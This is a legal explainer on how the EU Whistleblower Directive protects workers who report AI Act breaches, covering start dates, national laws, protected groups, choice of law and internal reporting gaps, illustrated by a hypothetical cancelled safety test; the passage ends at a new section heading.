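# How the EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who report AI Act breaches and AI risks

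## What do the AI Act and the Whistleblower Directive each do?

The Whistleblower Directive, a 2019 European Union (EU) law, requires every member state to protect people who report breaches of EU law that they came across at work. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses and puts duties on the companies behind many others. Under Article 87 of the Act, the Directive has applied to reports of AI Act infringements since 2 August 2026. An engineer who reports that an AI company has broken the Act can now claim protection if the company fires or demotes them for it, provided the report meets certain conditions.

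The AI Act sets out what an AI company must do, and so what there is to report. The Directive governs how the person who reports it may be treated afterwards. They are also different kinds of law, and this determines which one a worker can rely on in court.

### Regulation and directive

The AI Act is a regulation, so it is law in every member state from the day it applies, and no national parliament has to pass anything first. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026, ends with the usual statement that it is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States".

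A directive sets a result that each member state must achieve through its own laws. The Whistleblower Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), gave member states until 17 December 2021 to pass those laws, a step called transposition. They had two more years to require private employers with 50 to 249 workers to set up reporting channels. By July 2025 every member state had adopted a law, at least on paper, according to a guide to the Directive that Koivula and Koch wrote for the Future of Life Institute and the AI Whistleblower Initiative, two organisations that work on AI risk.

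An EU regulation leaves little for national law to do, as Ireland's example shows. Ireland's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act, which the president signed on 21 July 2026, has 139 sections. Yet the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026) describes it as a technical measure that adds nothing to companies' duties under the EU text. The Irish act sets up a coordinating office and gives Irish authorities the means to investigate, fine and prosecute. Without it, AI companies in Ireland would have had the same duties, but enforcement would have been weaker.

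A directive, by contrast, applies through national law. A worker dismissed by a private company in Dublin sues under the Irish whistleblower law, and one in Munich sues under the German law. The two laws can differ because the Directive sets minimum standards. Member states may give reporting persons more protection than it requires, but they may not use it as a reason to reduce protection they already gave.

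### The AI Act's four groups of duties

Under the amended text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Act applies to any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider is the company that develops the system or model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The Act excludes AI for exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. It also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

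Most of its duties fall into four groups.

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Lawmakers added the ninth in July 2026, banning AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent.

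The AI Act allows high-risk systems but sets heavy requirements for them. A system can be high-risk because it is used in an area the Act lists, such as recruitment, exam scoring, credit checks, policing or border control. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device or a lift. Providers of high-risk systems must, among other things, write technical documentation, provide for human oversight and complete a formal conformity assessment.

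The transparency duties are lighter and apply to many more companies. Chatbot providers must ensure that users are told they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Companies whose systems generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated, and whoever publishes a deepfake must label it.

The last group concerns general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which developers can build into many products. These duties apply to the model itself, whereas the other three groups mostly concern finished systems. Every provider must have a policy for complying with copyright law, publish a summary of the training content and, except for some open-source models, keep technical documentation. The most capable models carry what the Act calls systemic risk, a risk of large-scale harm specific to models that capable.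 The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer). Article 55 gives providers of these models further duties, including evaluating the model and assessing and mitigating its systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of these risks: chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the AI.

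### Who enforces what

Enforcement also differs between models and systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, oversees general-purpose models. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Systems are in principle overseen by national market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale obey EU rules. These authorities can demand a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*.

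The July 2026 amendment moved many systems from national authorities to the AI Office. The AI Office now has sole charge of a system when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on, as with a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model. It also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities still supervise some systems even if one company made both the system and the model, such as those in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers AI that the EU's own institutions use.

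For a worker at one of the big model developers, the AI Act's enforcer will usually be the European Commission. For a worker at a company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model, it will usually be a national authority. The Commission has warned that enforcement depends on member states appointing these authorities and funding them properly.

### What applies now and what waits

Most of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed most of the high-risk rules. The European Union said it did so because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The table gives the current dates. Where it lists "national authorities or AI Office", responsibility is divided as described in the previous paragraphs.

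| Duties | Start | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | National authorities or AI Office |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | AI Office |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026 | National authorities or AI Office |
| Ban on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | National authorities or AI Office |
| High-risk uses (hiring, credit, policing and others) | 2 December 2027 | National authorities or AI Office |
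| High-risk AI in regulated products (medical devices, lifts, toys) | 2 August 2028 | Mostly national authorities |

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone under them for the first year. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), enforcement of everything already in force formally began on 2 August 2026.

Older products also get extra time. Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply. Systems that generated synthetic content before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to meet the machine-readable marking requirement, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). High-risk systems that reach the market before the new requirements start to apply to them are mostly exempt until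 someone significantly changes their design, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

These dates matter to a whistleblower because a report has to concern a breach, and nobody can breach a duty that does not yet apply. An employee who reports in December 2026 that a CV-sorting tool falls short of the high-risk requirements would be reporting before those requirements apply to the tool's maker. The employee may still have a case on other grounds, since the Directive has long covered data protection, consumer protection and product safety, and Koivula and Koch note that some AI problems fall under these areas. The Directive also covers breaches that have not happened but are very likely to. A report that management has decided to ignore the rules when they start might qualify on that basis, but a complaint about how the tool works today probably would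 not.

### The Directive's bargain

The European Union gave its reasons for the Directive in the recitals, the numbered explanations before the articles. People who work for an organisation are often the first to know that it is doing harm, but many keep quiet because they fear retaliation. Before 2019, protection varied by country and policy area. Lawmakers had added whistleblower rules for financial services after the financial crisis, but environmental law had almost none. Weak protection in one country could also harm others, because unreported breaches could cross borders.

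Article 1 states that the Directive's purpose is to improve enforcement of EU law, and protecting workers is a means to that end. This helps explain why the Directive covers only reports that help authorities enforce certain EU rules, and doesn't create a general right to speak out on matters of conscience. It also explains why lawmakers limited it to information that people get through their work. Workers depend economically on the organisation they report, so they risk losing their jobs in a way that outsiders who complain to an authority do not.

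Koivula and Koch cite the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, which has led to more than $6.3 billion in monetary sanctions since 2010. This is good evidence that insiders can help enforcement by giving regulators information they lack. It is weaker evidence for the Directive, because the American programme pays successful informants, whereas the Directive offers no reward. The Directive protects people from retaliation if they report a covered breach through a permitted channel and on reasonable grounds.

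In Article 6 and the definitions before it, the European Union set the terms of that exchange. They come down to five tests for a worker:

1. The worker got the information through work, whether in a current job, a past one or a recruitment process.
2. The information concerns a breach in an area of EU law that the Directive covers. A breach is an act or omission that is unlawful, or one that defeats the purpose of the rules while keeping to their letter.
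3. At the time of the report, the worker had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and that it fell within the Directive's scope.
4. The worker used a permitted channel: a report inside the organisation, a report to a competent authority, or, under stricter conditions, a disclosure to the public.
5. The employer then did something to the worker because of the report, and it caused or may cause unjustified harm.

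The third test makes the second less strict. A worker who makes an honest mistake keeps the protection, but one who knowingly reports something false loses it. The worker needs only a reasonable suspicion, not proof, but unsubstantiated rumours and information that is already fully public don't qualify. Motive is irrelevant, so a tester who reports a breach mainly to embarrass a disliked manager has the same protection as one who reports it out of concern.

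Even under the third test, the worker must reasonably believe that somebody has broken or is about to break a covered EU law, or has found a way round its purpose. This is not quite the same as reasonably believing that a product is dangerous. In most industries the difference is small, because dangerous products tend to be illegal. It may be larger with advanced AI, since researchers can find a new kind of risk well before anyone has written a rule about it.

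Under the fifth test, an employer may still take decisions that the report did not prompt, including dismissing the person who made it. For example, it may close a whole department for lack of money.

### Two testers

In a hypothetical case, a company with offices in Dublin and Munich develops a general-purpose model using training compute well above the 10^25 threshold. The company's own release plan calls for a test of whether the model would help an unskilled user break into computer networks. In autumn 2026, as the launch date approaches, a manager drops the test, and the company releases the model across the EU.

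Two safety testers, one on an Irish contract in Dublin and one on a German contract in Munich, read an internal message in which a manager cancelled a model's safety test. Neither knows whether the model would have failed, and nobody outside the company knows that the test did not take place.

The release matters because the Act's exclusion for research and development would have been an obstacle if the company had kept the model in the laboratory. Koivula and Koch also consider it unclear whether risks from purely internal use would qualify. Both testers seem to meet some of the legal tests easily. They learned of the matter at work, and a manager's written message gives them reasonable grounds to believe it is true. They have not yet chosen a reporting channel, and the company has not taken any action against them.

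The second test depends on whether the manager broke the AI Act or only the company's own plan. The Act is the same in Dublin and Munich, so whether the manager broke it has the same answer for both testers. If the manager broke only the plan, the testers need a national law that goes further than the Directive, and their protection may depend heavily on which office they work in.

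## How and when did the Directive come to cover AI Act breaches?

The AI Act's only sentence on whistleblowers is Article 87, under which the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of the people who report them. Recital 172 gives the lawmakers' reason, which is that people who blow the whistle on infringements of the Act should have protection under EU law (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). Neither the article nor the recital sets out channels, deadlines or remedies, so a worker has to look for those in the Directive and in the national law that transposes it.

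Article 85 of the Act lets anyone who suspects an infringement complain to a market surveillance authority, but it does not prohibit employers from retaliating against people who complain. Without Article 87, the Act would give insiders only this right to complain.

### Why protection began a year after the duties on models

Article 113 of the AI Act sets 2 August 2026 as the general start date, with some exceptions. Chapter V, which contains the duties on general-purpose models, started on 2 August 2025. Article 87 follows the general date because it is in Chapter IX, on monitoring and enforcement, which has no exception as a whole. Lawmakers could have started Article 87 early, as they did with Article 78 on confidentiality, which is in the same chapter.

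The Commission's powers to demand documents from model providers and to evaluate their models are also in Chapter IX, so they did not apply until August 2026 either. Starting whistleblower protection together with enforcement makes some sense, since an authority that cannot yet act has less use for reports. But it makes little sense for workers, because for a year after the rules on models started to apply, and for 18 months after most of the bans did, an employee who reported a company for breaking the AI Act had no protection under Article 87.

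The July 2026 amendment changed neither Article 87 nor the general start date. The German version, *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), lists no changes between Article 77 and Article 95, and Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act shows no additions or deletions in Article 87.

The amendment still affected whistleblowers indirectly. Their protection began on schedule, but lawmakers had postponed the high-risk rules, which contain many of the duties whose breach workers might report.

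### The annex

Article 2 of the Directive normally determines which breaches it covers. There are three groups:

- breaches of the EU laws named in an annex, in ten areas that include product safety, the environment, consumer protection and privacy
- fraud and other breaches that harm the EU's finances
- breaches relating to the internal market, including competition, state aid and corporate tax rules.

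Lawmakers listed the laws in the annex individually, so a new law on product safety is not added just because of its subject. Article 2(2) lets member states extend protection to other areas or acts, according to the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2024), the EU's legal database.

Lawmakers have added to the Whistleblower Directive's annex several times, but they never added the AI Act. Part of the evidence is in the titles of EU laws, which name the older laws they amend. Germany's act implementing the AI Act, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), ends with a list of such titles. The titles of the EU's crowdfunding and crypto-asset regulations include the Whistleblower Directive, but the AI Act's title lists nine other laws and not this one. Article 110 of the AI Act adds it to the annex of a different directive, which lets consumer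 organisations sue on behalf of many people. According to the same German list, the Whistleblower Directive's latest amendment came from a directive on companies' due diligence in their supply chains, dated 13 June 2024, the same day as the AI Act.

The omission changes little at EU level. A regulation and a directive have the same rank, and under Article 87 of the AI Act the Directive applies whether or not the AI Act is in its annex. The AI Act also has no reporting procedure that would replace the Directive's. Under Article 3(1) of the Directive, special reporting rules take priority only if they are in a law listed in Part II of the annex.

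The omission matters more in national law. When lawmakers added the crypto-asset regulation to the annex, they gave member states until 30 December 2024 to adjust their own laws. Article 87 gives member states no deadline or instructions. A government could conclude in good faith that it does not need to act, and keep a whistleblower law whose list of covered breaches does not mention AI.

### Did the Directive cover the AI Act already?

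In November 2025 the Commission opened a channel for reporting AI Act breaches to the AI Office. In its commentary on the channel, *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) argued that the Directive protected workers even before Article 87 took effect, because the AI Act is a product safety law and the Directive already covers such laws. If that is right, protection for reporting breaches of each duty in the Act began when that duty did, and Article 87 only confirmed it. Koivula and Koch leave room for this reading when they write that protection "explicitly" covers the AI Act from August 2026.

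The argument has some merit, because the AI Act regulates high-risk systems with technical standards, conformity assessments, CE marks and market surveillance authorities, the same tools that the EU uses for toys and lifts. But the product safety part of the Directive's annex also identifies laws by name, referring to the EU's general product safety rules and to the lists of product laws attached to the 2019 regulation on market surveillance. The AI Act's title does not name that regulation among the laws it amends, whereas the title of the EU's 2024 Cyber Resilience Act, on the security of digital products, does. So the AI Act closely resembles the listed laws but does not seem to be one of them.

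The argument also fits badly with the duties in force before August 2026, which were mainly the bans and the duties on general-purpose models. The latter include a copyright policy and a summary of training content, which have little to do with product safety. The comparison with product safety works best for high-risk systems, but the duties for those systems had not started. A worker who knew an AI medical device was unsafe could in any case have relied on medical device law, which the annex does cover.

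Someone could also argue that the Directive's clause on internal market breaches covers breaches of the AI Act, since improving the internal market is one of the Act's stated aims. I doubt a court would accept this, because many of the product laws listed in the annex have the same aim, and lawmakers would have had no reason to list them if the clause already covered them.

The Commission took the opposite view to AIWI. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* quotes it as saying that protection would "only extend" to AI Act reports from 2 August 2026. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes a Commission passage on workers who break confidentiality agreements to report, which said there was "currently" no legal protection against retaliation. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) gives a softer version,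 that protection would not "automatically" apply. The Commission also accepted that some AI matters were already covered by product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security law.

The Commission's and AIWI's positions were closer than they look. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* attributes to Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, only the claim that product safety rules may already cover certain AI concerns, which the Commission had conceded. The AIWI commentary also warned workers that they would have no legal protection from retaliation in the EU until August 2026, so it was not asking them to risk their jobs on the broader claim. The Commission's reading does not bind the courts, but it fits the annex better.

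### Reports from before August 2026

If a model provider had no copyright policy in spring 2026 and dismissed an employee that May for telling the AI Office, the employee probably has no claim under Article 87. They would need to show that the report also concerned a law listed in the Directive's annex, or rely on a national law that covers more than the Directive.

An employee who reports the same facts today is in a much better position, because the Directive covers breaches that have already occurred. The duty applied to the provider when the breach occurred, and the report comes after Article 87 took effect.

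The outcome is less clear if the employee reported in June 2026 and the company dismissed them in September. The company could argue that the report was unprotected when the employee made it. The employee could answer that new EU rules normally apply immediately to the future effects of existing situations, and that the company dismissed them when the new rule was already in force. The employee's argument seems stronger, though a court could disagree. Anyone still employed who reported before August 2026 can avoid much of the doubt by repeating the report.

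### Germany's number 10

Section 2(1) of Germany's Whistleblower Protection Act is a numbered list of the breaches it covers. Article 2 of the implementing act of 22 July 2026 inserted a new number 10, for breaches of the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). The implementing act appeared in the Bundesgesetzblatt, the federal law gazette, on 28 July and took effect the next day, four days before Article 87 of the AI Act did.

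Number 10 covers the whole AI Act, including the duties on general-purpose models that the AI Office enforces, even though most of the implementing act is about which German authorities supervise AI systems. Unlike the section on fines, which refers to the text of 13 June 2024, number 10 does not specify a version of the AI Act. It therefore presumably includes later additions, such as the ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent.

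If the manager who cancelled the safety test broke the AI Act, German law therefore covers a report about it from the Munich tester.

The tester might have had this protection much sooner. *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung*, an early draft by Germany's economy and justice ministries, already proposed a number 10. The ministries planned for the law to take effect the day after publication, and they were working towards an EU deadline of 2 August 2025 for setting up AI authorities. If Germany had met that deadline, its workers would have been protected under national law a year before Article 87 applied. The government did not send its bill to parliament until 9 March 2026.

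Austria, Finland, Poland and Italy also use lists to define what their whistleblower laws cover. A worker in one of these countries should check whether the current list includes the AI Act, by name or by its number, 2024/1689. Ireland had less need to add an entry for the AI Act, because its law protects reports of failures to comply with almost any legal obligation.

### If the national list leaves out the AI Act

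A worker whose national law omits the AI Act would have to argue from EU law. Against a private employer, that is difficult.

A directive binds member states, and private parties cannot normally enforce it against each other. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, confirmed this in 1994 in the case of Paola Faccini Dori, who wanted to cancel an English course she had signed up for. An EU directive required a right to cancel, but Italy had not written it into national law. The Court held that she could not rely on the directive against the company that sold her the course. Under this rule alone, a worker dismissed for reporting an AI Act breach could not use the Whistleblower Directive against a private employer.

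Article 87 gives the worker an extra argument because it is part of a regulation, which can create rights and duties between private parties. The worker would argue that lawmakers made the Directive's protections part of the AI Act by writing that the Directive "shall apply", so those protections now bind employers directly.

The employer would reply that the Directive still consists mostly of instructions to governments. It requires member states to prohibit retaliation and provide remedies, but lets them choose how. If Article 87 makes those instructions apply to AI Act reports, the state still has the duty to act. The employer could cite the Court's 2001 judgment in *Monte Arcosu*, about a Sardinian company that wanted recognition as a farmer under EU regulations. The regulations left member states to define which companies qualified, and Italy had not done so. The Court held that the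 company could not derive the right from the regulations alone.

The German documents give some support to each side. The Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Klimaschutz and Bundesministerium der Justiz wrote that number 10 would ensure that German whistleblower law applied to AI Act breaches, as Article 87 requires. This suggests that they did not want to rely on Article 87 alone. The government's later bill, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), states that all duties on companies come directly from the AI Act and that the bill adds none. That might imply that employers were bound anyway, but the statement comes from a general estimate of compliance costs, and its drafters were probably not thinking about whistleblowers.

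The employer's argument looks stronger, at least against a worker who can rely only on Article 87. The article has applied for just four months, so the Court of Justice has not had time to settle the point.

The worker has other options. National courts must interpret national law in line with EU law as far as its wording allows. If a national list includes "product safety" as a general area, a judge could cite Article 87 to read the AI Act into it. A closed list of named laws leaves much less room for this. A worker in the public sector can rely directly on the Directive's clear and unconditional provisions, because the employer is part of the state that failed to act. A worker who loses against a private employer may be able to claim damages from the state, though this requires a second lawsuit and a high standard of proof.

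### Duties that have not started yet

A report about a high-risk duty that does not yet apply can qualify only as a report of a future breach, which must be "very likely to occur".

An engineer might report in December 2026 that the company's CV-sorting tool keeps no logs of its operation. High-risk recruitment systems will have to be able to keep such logs from 2 December 2027. The Directive's definition does not require the duty to apply on the day of the report. If the company is very likely to put a tool without logs on the market after the December 2027 date, a breach is very likely to occur, and the report should qualify.

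It is hard to show that a breach is "very likely". The company has a year to add logging, so the tool's lack of it today proves little. An email in which a director decides to do without logs and risk the fine would be much better evidence, as would a development plan for 2028 with no logging in it. The missing logs would also be stronger evidence in November 2027 than they are now.

Another obstacle is that the AI Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market, so a tool that the company sells to private employers today may never breach the logging duty. The engineer's report would have to concern a new product or major redesign that the company releases after the start date.

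A company might rush a product out in November 2027 to escape the duties. An employee could try to report the early release as an act that defeats the purpose of the rules. But lawmakers themselves exempted existing products, so it would be hard to argue that a company defeats the AI Act's purpose by using the exemption.

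## Who at an AI company is protected, and on what conditions?

Article 4 of the Directive covers almost everyone who learns of a breach through work, regardless of their nationality, whether they are employees, or whether they are paid. In the recitals, the European Union explained that enforcement needs information from the broadest possible range of insiders. The table applies the list in Article 4 to AI companies.

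| Group in Article 4 | Example | Possible retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Workers, including part-time, fixed-term and agency staff | Research engineer | Dismissal, demotion, transfer |
| Self-employed people | Freelance red-teamer, who attacks a model to find its weaknesses | Early end to the contract |
| Staff of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers | Data labeller, who sorts or rates training examples for an outside firm | Removal from the project |
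| Volunteers and trainees | Unpaid intern | Bad reference |
| Shareholders | Early investor with access to company reports | Financial loss |
| Board members | Non-executive director | Intimidation, damage to reputation |
| Former staff | Researcher who has moved to another company | Blacklisting |
| Job applicants | Candidate who learns of a breach in an interview | Blacklisting |

The list is a minimum, so a court can add to it.

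### Outsiders who work with the company

The breach can be at the reporting person's own employer or at another organisation they deal with through work, so a labeller employed by a supplier can report the AI company that buys the labels.

The same rule covers a tester at an outside firm that evaluates models. The firm itself can't be a reporting person, because the Directive defines one as a natural person, meaning a human being. But Article 4(4) protects organisations that the reporting person owns or works for, so if the AI company cancels the firm's contract because of the tester's report, the firm has a claim too. The firm would be in a weaker position if it had sent the report in its own name, because there might then be no reporting person connected with it.

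University researchers who study a public chatbot may not be protected. Unlike ordinary customers, who fall outside the Directive, these researchers get their information through work. But the Directive defines a work-related context as one in which the person could suffer retaliation for reporting, and a company has few ways to retaliate against researchers it has no relationship with. A researcher who depends on the company for special access to its models has a stronger claim to protection. Some members of NEIWA (2026), a network of European whistleblowing authorities, want lawmakers to delete the retaliation condition from the definition because it could significantly narrow the Directive.

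NEIWA's members are also unsure how to interpret "shareholders" and "volunteers". Someone who owns a few shares in a listed company and hears about a breach from a neighbour probably doesn't qualify, because the information must come from a work-related context. A former employee who kept their shares doesn't need to count as a shareholder to be protected for reporting what they learned in the job, because Article 4 covers former staff separately.

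Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) ask in *Whistleblowing and the machine* whether the Directive protects people who delegate reporting to an AI agent. The Directive's text does not settle this.

### Facilitators, colleagues and relatives

A facilitator is a natural person who confidentially helps someone report in a work-related context. A facilitator could be a colleague who helps the Munich tester find the right reporting office, or a union representative who gives advice. Facilitators have the same protection against retaliation as the person they help.

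Under Article 4, colleagues and relatives who did not help also have this protection if they could suffer retaliation in a work-related context. The recitals describe relatives who also have a work connection with the reporting person's employer or its customers. A spouse on the same company's sales team clearly fits that description, while one who works for an unrelated company has a weaker claim, although Article 4 itself does not require such a connection.

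The Directive defines a facilitator as a natural person, so a support organisation such as AIWI is not one. Koivula and Koch also read the definition this way. In *Raising the Floor*, its 2026 comparison of all 27 national laws, the American whistleblower organisation Government Accountability Project instead counts civil society organisations among the facilitators that the Directive protects. This is hard to reconcile with the definition. The study also lists France and Greece, which protect such organisations, among the countries that go beyond the Directive's requirements.

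The rule that protects the tester's evaluation firm usually won't protect the organisation, because it requires a work-related connection with the reporting person, and somebody who privately asks a charity for advice usually has none. An individual adviser at the charity meets the requirement of being a natural person, but would still have to show that they helped in a work-related context. The Directive doesn't specify whether the adviser's own job is enough. So if an AI company sues a support organisation for handling its documents, the organisation may have to rely on national law for its defence.

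### Reasonable grounds

Article 6 protects people on the list only if they have reasonable grounds for their report, report a covered breach and use a permitted channel.

Suppose the Munich tester reports that the company released its model without the planned cybersecurity test, but another team had quietly run it. The tester is still protected, because the manager's message gave good reason to believe the report was true at the time. If a colleague had shown the tester the results the day before the report, the tester would have no protection. Article 23 also requires member states to penalise people who knowingly report false information, and to provide for compensation for the damage those reports cause.

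A careless report falls between an honest mistake and a lie. Under the recitals, whether the person who made it is protected depends on their circumstances and the information available to them. A court could therefore expect more checking from a head of evaluations, who can open every test record, than from a labeller who sees one task at a time.

Reasonable grounds are also enough on legal questions. The tester doesn't have to prove that the model's training passed the 10^25 threshold if internal documents treat it as a model with systemic risk. The tester also doesn't have to be right about whether dropping the test broke Article 55, which a later section discusses. This helps workers a great deal while courts have hardly interpreted the AI Act.

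Some NEIWA members want to add a condition that the office receiving a report must find it sufficiently substantiated before the person who made it is protected. Article 6 currently has no such check, and adding one would make protection less predictable, because workers could not know before reporting how an official would rate their evidence. Other members want the Directive to state that countries may not add conditions.

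Early versions of the Directive required whistleblowers to report in good faith. According to Government Accountability Project, lawmakers dropped the requirement because it let employers make the case about the whistleblower's motives. Motive alone no longer affects protection, but a company can still cite a researcher's grudge as evidence that the researcher never believed the report.

### Anonymous reports

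Member states can decide whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. NEIWA found that national practice ranges from full acceptance to total prohibition. In every member state, however, if an employer later identifies and retaliates against someone who reported anonymously, that person has the same rights as someone who signed their report.

Anonymous reporters may find those rights harder to use. In court, the employer has to justify its action only after the worker shows that they made a report and suffered harm. An anonymous reporter therefore needs proof that they wrote the report, such as the case number or the login to the reporting platform.

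Anonymity is also fragile in a small team. If five people saw the message that cancelled the test, the company has five suspects and might dismiss one who did not report anything. The dismissed worker could claim protection as a colleague connected with the person who reported, since Article 4 does not require colleagues to have helped. But the worker might not know who sent the report, and the person who sent it might not want to come forward.

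### Contracts "governed by EU law"

The Directive does not require a person's contract or professional relationship to be governed by EU law. Koivula and Koch nevertheless write that the relationship "must be governed by EU law", and AIWI similarly limits protection to people whose contracts are under EU law. A contract is normally governed by the law of a particular country rather than by EU law as such. It matters which country's law applies, and courts in every member state except Denmark use the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008* (2008), known as Rome I, to decide this for contracts.

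Under Article 8 of Rome I, an employer and an employee may choose the law for their contract. If they don't, the law of the country where the employee habitually works applies or, failing that, the law of the country from which they habitually work. If neither country can be determined, the law of the country where the business that hired them is located applies. If the contract is more closely connected with another country, a court can apply that country's law instead. A choice of law cannot deprive employees of protections that they would have had without it and that the parties may not contract out of. Article 24 of the Directive requires member states to make whistleblower rights protections of this kind.

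An engineer who lives and works in Munich for a San Francisco company keeps Germany's whistleblower protection even if the contract chooses California law, because German law would apply without that choice. Koivula and Koch reach the same result, but it contradicts their general rule, since California law governs the contract. AIWI's wording, taken literally, wrongly implies that the engineer has no protection.

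The result could be different for an employee whom the company sends from California to Munich for six months. Under Rome I, work abroad is temporary if the employee is expected to return, so California remains the habitual place of work. The employee would have to argue that German whistleblower rules are "overriding mandatory provisions", meaning rules that a country considers so crucial to its public interests that they apply whatever law governs the contract. Under Rome I, courts should interpret this category narrowly.

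The AI Act binds a company that sells its model in the EU, so an engineer who works for that company in San Francisco may know of a real breach. But the engineer's employment has no connection with a member state, so AIWI is right that a California-based employee can report to the AI Office without gaining EU protection against retaliation. The engineer could point out that neither Article 4 of the Directive nor Article 87 of the AI Act mentions territory. However, the remedies are in national laws, and it is hard to see which country's law would apply.

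The San Francisco engineer would have a better case if their contract chose Irish law. Koivula and Koch consider people outside the EU covered if they have an EU employment contract, and Rome I upholds such a choice of law. But a national whistleblower law may have its own territorial limits, and an American court would use American rules to decide which law applies. The engineer would have a stronger case if the employer were an Irish company that they could sue in Ireland.

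### Freelancers across borders

Article 8 of Rome I protects only employees. If a freelance contract does not choose a law, the law of the country where the freelancer is based normally applies. Kenyan law would therefore normally govern the contract of a self-employed labeller in Nairobi who works remotely for a Berlin company, and the labeller probably has no protection under the Directive. A clause choosing German law would help, but the same doubt about territorial limits applies. Evidence that the labeller is really an employee, such as the company directing the work, would also help, though the habitual place of work would still be Kenya.

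Freelancers in the EU may also lack protection if their contract specifies non-EU law. Suppose a self-employed red-teamer in Munich signs a San Francisco company's standard contract, which specifies California law. Rome I preserves the mandatory rules of Germany, or of the EU, only if everything else about the situation is located there, and the client is American. Koivula and Koch's claim that people based in the EU are covered even under a non-EU contract is therefore less certain for freelancers than for employees.

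The red-teamer has a good precedent in *Ingmar* (2000). A British sales agent worked in the United Kingdom, then a member state, for a Californian company under a contract that chose California law. The Court of Justice held that the agent could still claim the compensation that an EU directive guaranteed to such agents. The red-teamer could argue that the Whistleblower Directive also applies despite a contract's choice of non-EU law, because it expressly covers self-employed people and does not allow contracts to limit their rights. The argument is strong, but *Ingmar* concerned a different directive.

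Article 4 also covers people who have no contract, such as job applicants and shareholders. Other rules decide which country's law applies to them, because Rome I excludes negotiations before a contract and most questions of company law.

### People whose job is to find risks

Safety testers, red-teamers and compliance officers routinely report problems to their managers as part of their job, which whistleblower organisations call "duty speech". Article 4 does not exclude anyone for holding such a job, but it is unclear whether the channel they use qualifies, because these reports usually go to a manager or into a project file rather than to the company's whistleblowing office.

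The Government Accountability Project argues that the Directive covers people who report breaches internally as part of their job. The Directive defines internal reporting as any oral or written communication of information on breaches within an organisation, without mentioning a particular office. The group's study also relies on recital 62, which extends protection to people who report because their job duties require it.

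However, the text of Article 6 suggests that routine reports to a manager are not protected. It protects those who report internally "in accordance with Article 7", which refers to the channels and procedures that companies must set up. Recital 62 is also weaker support than the study suggests, because it concerns legal duties to report to public authorities.

NEIWA accepts that the current wording might exclude informal reports to managers or colleagues, and asks for clarification. Its members see many people who tell their manager first and go to the official channel later, with no protection in between. Tom Devine of Government Accountability Project warned lawmakers about this gap during negotiations on the Directive, in Whistleblowing International Network's *The Duty Speech Loophole* (2019), but most national laws have not closed it.

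The gap is a problem for AI safety because companies rely on testers to raise problems quickly and informally. Whistleblowing International Network's *All internal reporting must be clearly protected by law* argues that sending every report through a designated officer delays information that managers need. Yet a tester who follows the normal process may have less protection than one who goes straight to the whistleblowing office.

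Reporting a test result through the right channel does not always protect the tester. A finding that a model can write working malware, for example, concerns a risk, but the tester also needs reasonable grounds to believe that there is a breach.

The doubt about channels could affect the two testers if each tells the manager that releasing the model without the test would break the AI Act. German law defines a report as information given to an internal or external reporting office, so the Munich tester's reply probably doesn't count. Irish law protects workers who tell their employer directly. It excludes matters that the worker is employed to detect, unless they involve the employer's own conduct, as they do here. The Dublin tester's reply therefore has a good chance of counting.

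The Munich tester should send the same message to the company's reporting office or to an authority right away. If the manager takes the tester off the project first, the company can argue that the tester had not yet made a protected report.

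## Is failing to reduce a systemic risk a breach of EU law?

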